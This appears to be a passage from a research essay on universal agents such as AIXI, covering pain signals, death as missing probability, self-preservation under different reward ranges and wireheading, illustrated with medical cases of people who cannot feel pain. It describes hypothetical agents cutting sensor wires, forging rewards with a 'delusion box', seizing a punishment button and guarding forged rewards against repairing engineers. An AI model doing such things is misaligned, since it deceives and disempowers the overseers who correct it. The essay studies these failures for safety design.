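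### People who cannot feel pain

Cohen and colleagues compare mentoring to raising a child. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that she may break an arm but not her neck, until she can judge which unknown dangers to avoid. Most children also learn from pain, though a few can't feel it.

Gwern, who wrote the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, brought up such people in a comment under Wyeth's post. Gwern was replying to Hutter's argument from belief in souls, and said that anyone who cites people as proof that an agent can solve the anvil problem without built-in pain must first show that people solve it without pain, which people don't do. The essay helps explain why pain matters. A business that learned only whether it had gone bankrupt would get one bit of feedback on billions of decisions, and an animal that learned only from its own death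 would get that bit too late to use it.

Medical reports confirm the injuries. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006) traced one form of the condition to a single gene in three families from northern Pakistan. HealthDay's *Rare Gene Mutation Removes All Ability to Feel Pain* puts the number of patients at six. The first case was a ten-year-old boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre. He had died by his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off a house roof.

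*Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* covers a larger group, with a form of the condition in which people neither feel pain nor sweat. It combines three new patients with 178 from earlier reports. Of these 181 people, 135 had mutilated themselves, 115 had broken bones or deformed joints, and 43 had recurrent infections. Another report on this form, *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis*, attributes many of the wounds to curiosity. A universal agent might drop an anvil on its own head for a similar reason, to see what happens.

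Early deaths are harder to count. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* cites older estimates that almost 20 per cent of affected children died before age three, and adds that outcomes have improved considerably with earlier diagnosis and closer care. Some of those children may have died from overheating rather than injury, because they couldn't sweat. *Hereditary sensory autonomic neuropathy presenting as bifid deformity to the tongue* states that injuries and fractures are why patients with severe forms of a wider group of nerve disorders rarely reach adulthood, but gives no count.

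Wyeth replied to Gwern that neither he nor Hutter had been thinking of people who cannot feel pain. He expected that a sufficiently smart and single-mindedly goal-directed agent would avoid such injuries even without pain sensors. Of the 181 patients, 135 had an intellectual disability, so they are a poor test of his claim. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people who are a better test because they had normal intellect. They could tell warm from cold but not whether food was hot enough to burn them, so they remained at risk of injury.

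Knowledge can partly make up for a lack of pain. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers as a baby without distress. By the time she was five, adults had got her to stop through teaching and reasoning, and the sight of blood upset her. But when she broke a bone in her foot at four, doctors mistook the break for an infection, and weeks passed before anyone X-rayed her foot. *Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a woman of 37 who had injured her eyes and tongue, burned herself and broken bones as a child. Her medical history was otherwise unremarkable until she developed nerve pain after childbirth.

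Other adults fared worse. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy in a Patient With Congenital Insensitivity* describes a 42-year-old man who often burned his fingers on cigarettes. In his thirties, small repeated injuries and painless fractures destroyed several of his joints. Erdil, Bilsel and colleagues (2012) treated a 37-year-old woman who had broken bones in her legs at various times and finally needed a new hip (*Total hip arthroplasty in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain*).

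The boy with the knives could see what he was doing to his arms but had no reason to stop. The man with the ruined joints lacked information, because he couldn't feel the small injuries as they happened. Wyeth's goal-directed agent would have a reason to avoid damage if it expected damage to reduce its later reward. It would still need a way to detect wear in a joint, but a strain gauge would do, and nobody would have to connect the gauge to the reward.

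So Gwern is right that people don't show that an agent can manage without pain, but the cases don't refute Wyeth either. Many of the patients are children, who know little and plan poorly with or without pain. The adults survived childhood, often with help, and doctors are more likely to write about a patient with a shattered hip than about one who stays well. None of these people pursues a single goal as AIXI would, and they keep other protections that AIXI would lack, such as V_V's inborn fear of cliffs, which doesn't depend on having felt a fall.

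## What the agent expects when its signals stop

An agent can learn from pain only about damage it survives. If an anvil crushes a robot's processor, the robot may receive no further percepts, including pain. Whether AIXI avoids the anvil then depends on how likely it thinks its percepts are to stop and the value it assigns to receiving no more of them.

### Death as missing probability

Suppose the delivery robot is about to cross a road. One of AIXI's programs gives a probability of 0.6 to a percept with reward 0.8, and 0.3 to a percept with reward 0.1. These add up to 0.9, and the program doesn't assign the remaining 0.1 to any percept.

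For an environment $\nu$, a history $h_{<t}$ and an action $a_t$, this shortfall is

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

Some programs in the mixture produce percepts for a while and then compute forever without producing another. Designers can't keep these programs out, because no algorithm can identify all of them.

Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, because an agent is a rule for choosing an action given a history that ends in a percept. If the next percept never comes, the agent can't act again. This definition of death doesn't require a description of a body or of anything that might destroy it. It is also very general, because for any sequence of death probabilities, some environment has shortfalls that match it.

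### Why receiving nothing counts as zero

AIXI finds the expected reward for crossing the road by multiplying each reward by its probability and adding the results, which gives $0.6\times0.8+0.3\times0.1=0.51$. The missing 0.1 of probability adds nothing to the sum.

Martin and colleagues compare this environment with a second one, which they build as follows:

1. Add a new percept, the death percept, with a reward of 0.
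2. Leave the probabilities of all the ordinary percepts unchanged.
3. Give the missing probability, here 0.1, to the death percept.
4. Once the death percept has appeared, repeat it at every later step, whatever the agent does.

The probabilities now add up to one. The expected reward for crossing is $0.51+0.1\times0$, which is still 0.51. Expected reward is also unchanged at every later step, because histories without the death percept keep their probabilities and rewards, and the death percept always gives zero reward. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments, so an agent that maximises value will act the same way in both.

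AIXI acts as if death were a permanent state with reward 0, even though nobody chose that number and no program has to represent it.

### Rewards above and below zero

Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that already knows its true environment. They assume the agent always has at least one action with nonzero value.

If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. Such an action has value 0. Some other action has a nonzero value, which must be positive because no reward is negative, so the agent prefers that action.

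If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available, because death is worth 0 and any action that might let the agent continue is worth less than 0.

These theorems cover only certain death at the next step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with a risk of death instead. Action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$ of its face value. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth

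$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\times2^{-t}\times2=\frac{2}{3},$$

so the safe policy is better. But if the designers subtract 3 from both rewards, making them −2 and −1, the safe policy is worth −2 and the risky one −1/3. The risky policy is now better.

In an environment that never ends, adding the same number $c$ to every reward raises the value of every policy equally and changes no decisions. When the agent can die, it collects the extra reward only while it is alive:

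$$V^\pi_{r+c}=V^\pi_r+c\sum_t\gamma_t\,P^\pi(\text{alive at step }t),$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the discount on rewards at step $t$. A positive $c$ favours policies that keep the agent alive longer, and a negative one favours policies that end sooner. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no decisions, because death stays at 0 and everything else keeps its proportions. Martin and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward range determines, in a sense, how strongly a universal agent tries to preserve itself.

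### When destruction looks better than repair

Suppose a damaged delivery robot has ten steps left in its planning horizon. It can spend them in a workshop, where its sensors lower the reward to −0.2 per step, for a total of −2. Driving into a crusher looks better, because the robot would then receive nothing, which counts as 0.

If the designer adds 1 to every reward, the repair brings 0.8 per step, or 8 in total. The crusher still brings 0, so the robot goes to the workshop. The injury and the sensors are the same as before, and a painful step is still worse than a painless one by the same amount.

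A longer future can also make repair worthwhile. If the robot earned 0.5 per step after leaving the workshop, five steps of work would more than make up for the −2. A robot whose pain never ended would have no such earnings to offset it.

Designers therefore have to fix the range of the total reward when they choose a penalty for pain. This conclusion applies the theorems' reasoning to pain and repair, which Martin and colleagues don't discuss. The earlier formula that combined progress with pain avoids the problem because it kept the reward between 0 and 1. A corrosion sensor that subtracts 0.3 from the reward avoids it only if the robot's other rewards never fall below 0.3.

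Engineers who train robots in simulation can add a separate penalty for the end of a trial, as they did for the four-legged robot that learned to do flips. AIXI's standard definition has no such penalty.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might be useful as a tripwire. An agent that preferred to be destroyed might destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself until it threatened people. Designers would not have to write an explicit shutdown condition that the agent might learn to evade. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

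### What survival teaches

AIXI doesn't know its true environment, so it has to estimate its chance of dying. In a safe environment, the estimate correctly falls towards zero. Martin and colleagues prove that it also falls towards zero in a dangerous environment, as long as the agent survives.

Suppose two programs make the same predictions about what the robot will see, except that the risky one gives each step a 1 per cent chance of being the last. Normalisation, the rescaling that helped joint AIXI learn, turns the risky program into the safe one. Each time the robot survives a step, the risky program's weight relative to the safe one's falls by 1 per cent. Even if the risky program starts 32 times heavier, the two have equal weight after about 345 steps. After another 459, the safe program is about 100 times heavier.

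Martin and colleagues prove that the risky program never becomes more probable relative to its safe counterpart, whatever the agent experiences. Painful near misses don't change this, because both programs assign them the same probability relative to other percepts. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky program, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

They also prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero as it continues to survive. The total expected squared difference between its predictions and those of the normalised true environment is at most $\ln 2$ times that environment's description length. This total is finite, so the differences must shrink towards zero.

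This is more reasonable than it sounds. If 1,000 robots start in the risky world and 1,000 in the safe one, about 10 of the first group and all 1,000 of the second will still be running after 459 steps. A survivor that doesn't know which world it is in should therefore give odds of about 100 to 1 that it is in the safe one. But the ten survivors in the risky world would be wrong, and they may take more risks as a result. With a constant 1 per cent risk at each step, they will probably die long before their estimate gets close to zero.

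AIXI can still expect to die from actions it hasn't taken. In Martin and colleagues' example, one action is always safe and the other sends the agent over a cliff to certain death. AIXI takes the safe action every time. Martin and colleagues write that it "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". A program in which the cliff is deadly and one in which it is harmless assign the same probability to everything AIXI has experienced, so their relative probabilities don't change. If they are the only two candidates and the deadly one starts with a probability of 30 per cent, it still has 30 per cent after a million safe steps.

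Designers would welcome this in a robot that can keep away from cliffs. A mountain rescue robot is worse off, because every dangerous rescue it survives makes the next one look safer. The tripwire has a similar weakness, because a suicidal AIXI that tried and failed to destroy itself would become less confident that the method worked.

### Whether AIXI can expect to die at all

If AIXI's mixture includes programs whose percepts stop, AIXI assigns some probability to receiving nothing more, even if that probability later shrinks. So for such a mixture, Bensinger's dialogue on LessWrong goes too far in claiming that whatever AIXI expects after the anvil falls, it implicitly knows that death is impossible.

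Bensinger makes a better argument in response to his character Xia, who suggests adding programs that halt. A program that reproduces everything AIXI has experienced and then halts needs an extra rule for halting, so there is always a simpler program that reproduces the same experiences and carries on. Bensinger says that for AIXI, predicting the end is like seeing 6, 4, 2 and predicting that the next item will be PINEAPPLE. He also imagines someone who keeps getting burned and cut in implausible ways while making toast, and who would hardly conclude from this that another attempt might end the universe.

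How much the possible end of its percepts deters AIXI depends on the length of the extra rule and on the value of death. Suppose the rule "stop when the anvil hits the processor" takes 20 extra bits. AIXI then assigns a probability of about one in a million to its percepts ending. If death is worth 0 and no rewards are negative, this possibility lowers the value of dropping the anvil by only about a millionth, so a very small expected benefit could outweigh it. AIXI can expect its percepts to stop, but Bensinger is right that this may do little to protect it.

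Bensinger thinks an AIXI robot that has spent its life in a laboratory will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it has learned that its camera lens gets gritty, it might think that smashing the camera will improve the view. It might even expect to lift heavier objects once its clumsy body is gone.

Xia replies, much as Wyeth did about damaged actuators, that AIXI can learn from experience that a dead motor makes its actions useless. For a robot that has had broken motors, this seems a better prediction than telekinesis, and it gives the robot a reason to avoid the anvil even if it doesn't expect its percepts to end. Bensinger answers that some people believe partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete destruction frees it. A program that encodes this belief needs an extra rule to make total damage have the opposite effect of partial damage, and that rule also adds bits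 to the program's length.

Xia proposes several other repairs. AIXI could ignore all rewards after a fixed step, which Xia considers practically the same as being dead. Bensinger points out that designers choose this step in advance, while an accident could happen sooner. Designers could also delete every program in which good rewards continue after signs of imminent death. But they would have to recognise those signs in the percepts, and Bensinger asks whether they must list every sequence of camera pixels that might come just before death. Recognising the signs brings back much of the difficulty of defining the body.

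Xia suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed, for example by a falling anvil. Bensinger objects that the fear might spread to harmless things. If it didn't, he thinks AIXI would eventually learn from tests that the hell had nothing to do with anvils.

### Missing probability that doesn't mean death

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about an updated version of their paper, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified this interpretation.

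Wyeth explains why in the essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*. AIXI tends to expect its percepts to end at moments that are easy to describe. The moment of the robot's destruction may be one of them, but the millionth step is another, and nothing dangerous need happen then. AIXI might also correctly predict that its body will be destroyed and still expect percepts afterwards, such as darkness or a view of a world it can no longer affect. Wyeth often pictures the aftermath of his own death in these ways when he makes plans that will outlast him.

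Wyeth and Hutter suggest that when a program stops producing percepts, we can instead say that it makes no further predictions. The agent then needs a rule for the missing probability. It could normalise or assume the worst possible continuation. The table applies each rule to their example, in which action 2 earns twice as much as action 1 but may end the interaction.

| What the agent assumes when a percept is missing | Value of always choosing action 1 | Value of always choosing action 2 |
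|---|---|---|
| It has died and gets no more reward | 1 | 0.67 |
| It will get the lowest possible reward, 1, from then on | 1 | 1.33 |
| Nothing, because it has normalised the missing probability away | 1 | 2 |

Only the agent that treats a missing percept as death prefers the safe action. The pessimistic agent takes the risk because the lowest reward in this environment is 1, so even its worst case is fairly good.

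If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the pessimistic agent values every policy just as the standard one does, because the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros. The two agents differ when rewards can be negative. If the lowest reward is −1, a pessimistic robot at the crusher counts ten steps without percepts as −10, so it prefers the repair at −2. Adding 1 to every reward changes these totals to 0 and 8, which leaves the repair ahead by the same 8. Adding a constant therefore no longer changes the decision, so the theorem about suicidal agents depends on counting missing percepts as zero.

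Pessimism also has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate the value of each complete history from below, and those values are continuous and non-negative, then a program can also approximate the pessimistic value from below. Under the death interpretation, approximation from below can fail when rewards are negative.

Even so, Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason to be pessimistic. He thinks that treating the missing probability as unallocated gives some support to normalising it. One reader of the essay defended some pessimism, arguing that an agent can't improve results it can't predict, so those results will probably be worse than the ones it controls. A normalised AIXI would never expect its rewards to stop, so it could learn to avoid anvils only from the rewards it expected to receive afterwards.

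### Making the unknown look worse

Designers can also decide how bad a missing percept should be. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) mentions three options: normalise, use a default reward such as 0, or use a large negative reward, $-L$. The paper mainly studies a closely related agent whose actual rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose beliefs allow for rewards as low as $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, this agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. When its expected value, averaged over future steps with discounting, falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor chooses the action.

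The proof relies on programs much like the halting ones that Bensinger considered too complicated. Take a program that has predicted well so far and add a short one that scans the history and halts when a particular event occurs. From then on, the combined program gives a reward of $-L$ forever. If the addition takes 30 bits in all, AIXI gives this disaster a probability of at least $2^{-30}$ when the event first occurs. The agent's expected value is then at most

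$$1-(L+1)\,2^{-30},$$

which is −1 or lower once $L$ reaches about 2.1 billion. With $L$ that large, the agent won't choose to be the first to cause any event that such a short program can recognise. Dropping an anvil on the processor may be one such event. As with Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the protection works only if the mentor avoids the event too.

Bensinger worried that a fear of hell would spread to other things. Ebtekar and Cohen use that spread, because their agent fears everything sufficiently new. The disadvantage is that the agent may be unable to achieve results its mentors can't.

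The required $L$ also weakens another guarantee. The expected number of steps on which low value forces the agent to call a mentor is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $w_\mu$ is the starting weight of the true environment. If $L$ is 2.1 billion, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the true environment takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 1.5 trillion steps. At ten steps a second, that is more than 4,600 years. The actual number could be far lower, but the guarantee alone wouldn't reassure the mentor.

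### A world that goes on without the agent

In the comments under his dialogue, Bensinger objected that even a program that halts describes a possible end of everything, including AIXI, rather than a world without AIXI.

A Bayesian statistician replied in a comment that AIXI predicts its inputs, but its hypotheses are programs that can model an entire universe. Such a program could simulate a warehouse where the other robots keep working after the delivery robot is crushed, while sending AIXI no more percepts.

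Programs can represent this, as the commenter says, but AIXI's definition doesn't require them to. Wyeth notes that a program may leave out anything AIXI doesn't perceive. After the last percept, AIXI has nothing left to predict, so a program that keeps simulating the warehouse has no advantage over one that stops.

The difference also doesn't affect AIXI's choices, because AIXI receives no reward in either case. But the difference would matter to designers who want the parcels delivered. Suppose the robot could use its last step to unlock the warehouse door for its replacement. AIXI has no reason to do this if the robot will receive no reward for it, even if AIXI correctly predicts that the replacement would deliver every parcel.

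## Whether the agent protects its body or only its signal

AIXI values only the rewards it receives itself, so it has no reason to unlock the warehouse door for its replacement. It likewise values its own gripper only as a means to reward. A pain signal lowers the reward when the gripper is hot, so AIXI keeps the gripper cool, but only as long as heat continues to lower the reward.

Bensinger's LessWrong dialogue describes how that connection could fail when a person presses the punishment button. Once AIXI has linked its punishments to the hand near the button, it can test the link by going to the edge of the cliff alone, where nobody will punish it. With more data, AIXI would work out that whoever holds the button controls the reward. Its best policy would then be to seize the button and stop anyone who might take it back.

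AIXI's preferences concern only its own percepts, a trait Bensinger calls preference solipsism. A commenter, Gunnar Zarncke, thought people were in much the same position, because their bodies supply their reward and they can trigger it with drugs.

### Cutting the wire

Sensors wired to the reward don't need a watcher, but a robot with hands may be able to reach the wires. Suppose a robot unloads trays from an oven, with a thermometer in its gripper. Its reward is the earlier combination of progress and pain, with equal weights:

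$$r_t = 0.5\,g_t + 0.5\,(1-p_t).$$

| What the robot does | Progress | Pain reading | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets each tray cool before lifting it | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Lifts hot trays | 1 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Cuts the thermometer's wire | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lifts hot trays with the wire cut | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

While the thermometer works, the robot earns more by letting the trays cool, as its designers intended. But suppose it can cut the wire in two steps. If it has $H$ steps left, cutting the wire and then lifting hot trays earns $2\times0.5+(H-2)=H-1$, while letting the trays cool earns $0.75H$. Cutting the wire earns more whenever $H$ is more than 4. Over 20 steps, the robot earns 19 instead of 15, and its gripper is dangerously hot for 18 of them.

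The heat still damages the gripper after the robot cuts the wire. Suppose the gripper melts after ten steps of hot work, and the robot then makes no progress and earns 0.5 per step. Whether the robot cuts the wire and lifts hot trays or lets them cool, it now earns 15 over 20 steps. Over 100 steps, it earns 55 if it cuts the wire and lifts hot trays, and 75 if it lets them cool. A robot that has learned this and has many steps left will keep its gripper cool without any pain signal, for the reason Wyeth gave about broken actuators.

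Slower damage gives the robot no reason to leave the wire intact. If the heat gradually weakens the casing around the processor instead of melting the gripper, the robot may lose nothing within its planning horizon, and cutting the wire would again increase its expected reward.

Designers could treat silence as a sign of damage, as the makers of the Hong Kong electronic skin did. If a dead wire counted as a pain reading of 1, a robot that cut the wire and lifted hot trays would earn only 0.5 per step. To earn more, it would have to attach a device that imitates a cool thermometer. If that took ten steps, the robot would earn more overall as long as it had more than 20 steps left when it started. Even if the tampering took a full day, it would need only a little more than two days.

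A robot that can imitate the thermometer may also be able to imitate the circuit that sends the reward. It would then earn 1 at every step without lifting any trays, so it would have no reason to go near the oven. If it forged only the pain reading, it would still have a reason to do work that ruins its gripper.

### Four agents with a delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents that can rewrite everything they observe. Between the agent and the world they placed a "delusion box", which turns the world's observation $o^e_t$ into the one the agent receives:

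$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program $d_t$ to the box, which initially passes observations through unchanged. The world has no access to the program, and the agent has already explored enough to be as sure as necessary that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents, all modelled on AIXI, that differ only in what they value and how they weight the future.

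| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, the sooner the better | Forges those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Avoids using it all the time |

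The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box and $\bar r$ its average reward if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than $P$, because the reward is 1 if the box works. Leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

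$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The oven robot earns 0.75 per step by letting trays cool, so it would use such a box once it was 80 per cent sure that the box existed.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence. Its goal depends only on observations, and each step halves the value of success. Suppose the agent needs 12 steps to fetch a parcel, but can use the box to forge the observations of a fetched parcel in three. It will use the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-12}$, or about 0.2 per cent.

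The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because the real world is complicated and keeps causing prediction errors. The agent makes fewer errors learning that there is a box than learning everything about the world behind it. The knowledge-seeking agent prefers not to use the box, because an observation it forged itself can't rule out any of the environments that contain a box. It has to look at the world to learn more.

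Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent assumes that it already knows its environment, and they expect an agent that has to learn its environment to behave similarly.

The four agents also differ in how much they can still see. The reward-seeking agent overwrites only its reward and keeps its camera frames, so a robot of this kind could still see an anvil coming. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents replace the frames too, which blinds them.

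### A forged reward is worth guarding

Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and change the agent's program. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which receives a utility of 1 when its program matches the original and 0 otherwise. Even this agent can learn from something like pain. In one environment, taking action 0 deletes its program for one step, after which the environment restores it. After enough of these deletions, the agent never tries action 0 again, even if it has since become harmless.

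In a simplified case, the only two programs that can run are the reward-seeking agent's own and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box report a reward of 0. An intact agent that acts optimally sets its reward to 1 at every step, so the reward is 1 exactly when the original program is running. This reward equals the survival agent's utility, and both agents look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices.

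This complicates the objection that an agent trained by pain protects only its signal. Once the agent has captured the signal, losing its hardware means losing a stream of maximum rewards, and it gives up less reward than before by guarding that hardware. Suppose the oven robot has 1,000 steps left and could lower its risk of immediate destruction by one percentage point by spending 100 of them guarding its processor. While it still earns its reward by working, guarding lowers that reward from 0.75 to 0.5 per step, so the robot gives up 25 in total to protect an expected 7.5 at most. After it has forged its reward, it no longer needs to lift trays and gives up nothing by guarding, so even a tiny reduction in risk is worthwhile.

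The equivalence depends on several assumptions. Ring and Orseau prove it only for an agent that knows its environment, though they think a learning agent should eventually behave the same way. It also requires that the simpleton get no reward. If the box stayed at 1 after someone replaced the program, the agent would have no reason to prefer its own program. These agents, unlike AIXI, also take into account that whatever program is running will choose their later actions. AIXI would have a reason to guard the forged wire and its power supply, but it couldn't represent a crack in its chip as a threat to its choices. It would guard the chip only if it expected damage to the chip to end or lower its rewards.

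The survival agent also protects its program rather than its whole body. An arm matters only if it helps keep the program intact, and replacing the program with a better one counts as a loss. Engineers who come to repair the forged wire threaten the agent's reward, much as people who might take back the button do in Bensinger's dialogue. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent could keep using the box safely by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Designers who used pain signals to make a robot take care of itself might therefore get one that protects its processor, even against them, and neglects the rest of its body.

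Ring and Orseau think a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. It too must protect its program to keep choosing informative actions, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal. But protecting the program may not keep the body safe. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes curiosity without pain as a bad combination, because self-injury leads to strange states that are hard to predict. A knowledge-seeking robot would avoid damage that stopped it from learning, but it might not avoid losing one arm if it could learn from the loss.

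### A pain system that patients could switch off

Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated people with leprosy at a hospital in Carville, Louisiana, tried to build a pain system for patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. Engineers at Louisiana State University made metal sensors smaller than a shirt button, and Brand's team fitted them into a glove and a sock.

The team found it hard to choose when the sensors should give a warning. Breaking the skin normally takes more than 500 pounds of pressure per square inch, but one pound per square inch can kill skin if it lasts for hours, and a pressure that is harmless once can injure skin if it is repeated thousands of times. Living tissue also becomes more sensitive after an injury, which the sensors could not do. The team settled on fixed thresholds. The sensors cost about $450 each and wore out within a week or two, and short circuits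 set off false alarms.

The researchers first tried sound, using a device like a hearing aid that hummed at normal pressures, buzzed at slight danger and made a piercing noise at serious danger. When a patient turned a screwdriver too hard and the alarm went off, he assumed it was another false signal and kept turning. Blinking lights worked no better. The team concluded that the warning had to hurt, so they taped a small coil to the patient's armpit, where leprosy usually spares the nerves, and had it deliver electric shocks.

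Some volunteers quit. The others tended to take the shocks as punishment for breaking a rule rather than as a warning that their hand was in danger. According to *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Brand saw patients switch the shocks off, do something dangerous, and then switch them back on.

The patients ignored the noise and the lights, but AIXI couldn't ignore a pain signal in that way, because a lower reward always counts against an action. When the patients switched off the shocks, they acted more like the oven robot cutting its wire. But they switched the device back on afterwards, and the robot would have no reason to reconnect the thermometer. They seem to have wanted the protection but found it inconvenient at particular moments. They also had good reason to distrust a device that gave false alarms. So even people who cared about their hands for their own sake bypassed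 a signal they could easily turn off.

People with healthy nerves have no such switch. The essay argues that pain is useful because we can't turn it off, since we plan too badly to be trusted with that choice. Designers could similarly put a robot's wires where its hands can't reach. But people have also found ways to block their pain. A doctor injected a painkiller into a professional basketball player's badly injured ankle so that he could play, and a bone in the ankle broke during the game.

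### Goals about the gripper itself

Rats in a 1954 experiment neglected to eat so they could keep activating a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. Researchers call similar behaviour in artificial agents wireheading, and Hibbard treats the delusion box as a formal version of it. His solution is the model-based goal described earlier, with which the agent values outcomes according to its world model.

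For the oven robot, the value of a plan would then depend on how hot the model predicts the gripper will be. The model predicts that after the robot cuts the wire, the thermometer will read cool but the gripper will be hot, so lifting hot trays is still worth only 0.7 per step. Over 20 steps, cutting the wire and then lifting hot trays is worth $2\times0.5+18\times0.7=13.6$, which is less than the 15 from letting the trays cool. The robot leaves the wire alone because cutting it wouldn't cool the gripper. Hibbard compares this to people who refuse addictive drugs because they foresee that addiction would change their motives in ways they now consider bad.

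The proposal also came up in the comments under Bensinger's dialogue, where jimrandomh wrote that designers who define a goal over a sensory channel have "already lost", because either the goal is wrong or it contains a second system for working out what the sensors reveal about the world. The commenter thought an agent with a goal defined over a world model could find itself in the model, which would leave only the hard problem of deciding what it should value. Another commenter mentioned that Alex Mennen had described a version of AIXI with such a goal.

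Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 work on utility functions for AIXI also removes the need for the agent to add up rewards, but it assigns value to histories of actions and percepts, not to states of the world. Two histories with the same actions and percepts have the same value, whatever happened to the gripper. Designers could give a low value to histories in which the robot reaches for the wire and the temperature reading then freezes. But to recognise all such histories, the utility function would have to compute what the arm was doing from motor commands and camera frames, which would make it the second system jimrandomh described.

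### Which part of the model is the gripper

A robot whose goal is about its gripper can't gain by forging readings, but designers may not be able to write that goal down. The goal has to refer to something in AIXI's world model, so designers again have to find the gripper inside the agent's own programs. Pain signals avoid this difficulty because a signal always refers to something, but the robot can forge them.

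The designers could try to find the gripper's temperature in the model by searching for a quantity that matches the thermometer. But in every example where the wire is intact, both the temperature of the metal and the number on the wire match it. If the designers attach the goal to the number on the wire, the robot will cut the wire as readily as before. To separate the two quantities, they could cut the wire themselves, heat the gripper and measure its temperature with another thermometer. They would need a similar test for every kind of tampering the robot might discover.

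*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a goal can be about the state of the world and still reward self-deception. It writes a reward-seeking agent's goal as

$$u^{\mathrm{RL}}(s)=d_s(u'(s)),$$

where $u'(s)$ is the reward that the world generates in state $s$, and $d_s$ is what tampering in that state does to it. The state in which the oven robot lifts hot trays might generate a reward of 0.7, which the tampering turns into 1. This goal is a function of the state of the world, including the state of the wire, and the agent still prefers the state in which it has tampered. Moving the goal from percepts to the world therefore helps only if the designers choose the right things in the world.

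In a note to his LessWrong dialogue, Bensinger cites Daniel Dewey's proposal that an agent should gradually learn what people value. Designers would then not have to write the whole goal in advance, but the agent would need evidence about people's values. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* therefore distinguishes an agent that forges observations to satisfy its goal directly from one that shifts the evidence towards goals that are easier to satisfy. If the oven robot learned from the thermometer which object to keep cool, it might move the thermometer to a cold shelf and learn to look after the shelf.

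In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard accepts that model-based goals are imperfect. He argues that a goal should ideally depend directly on the state of the environment, but an agent only has a model of the environment, built from limited experience with limited computing power. Errors in the model cause errors in the goal, and he adds that such errors can cause serious failures less subtle than wireheading. This is a fair response to the objection that models are sometimes wrong, but designers still need a way to find the gripper in an accurate model.

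### Whether the agent could find itself

Designers might not have to find the robot themselves if the agent could do it for them, as jimrandomh suggested. The commenter Houshalter replied that predicting a sensory channel is straightforward, but that it wasn't clear how anyone would begin to write a program that models the universe and finds a copy of itself inside. Such a program would also need a way to assign a sensible value to any state of any computer program. Another commenter, matheist, asked how a goal could be about the world when an agent has direct access only to its perceptions.

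The discussion produced some partial answers. One commenter pointed out that any sufficiently powerful programming language lets a program refer to its own code, so an agent could carry a copy of its code and search its world model for matches. This works best if the model represents the processor's memory in a form the agent can compare with the copy. But if the search found two matches, the agent couldn't tell which one it was, like the two robots in identical bays.

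The commenter itaibn0 suggested that the agent could instead start by looking for itself at the points where actions enter the simulated world and percepts leave it. Every program to which AIXI gives weight must already distinguish the part of its world that AIXI's actions affect and AIXI's percepts come from. For the oven robot, those points include the motor wires, the camera and the reward circuit but, as before, not the processor.

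Neither search finds the gripper, so designers would still need a rule for getting from the code or the motor wires to the gripper, such as "protect whatever my commands move". That rule covers the gripper and the arm, but also the trays and the oven door.
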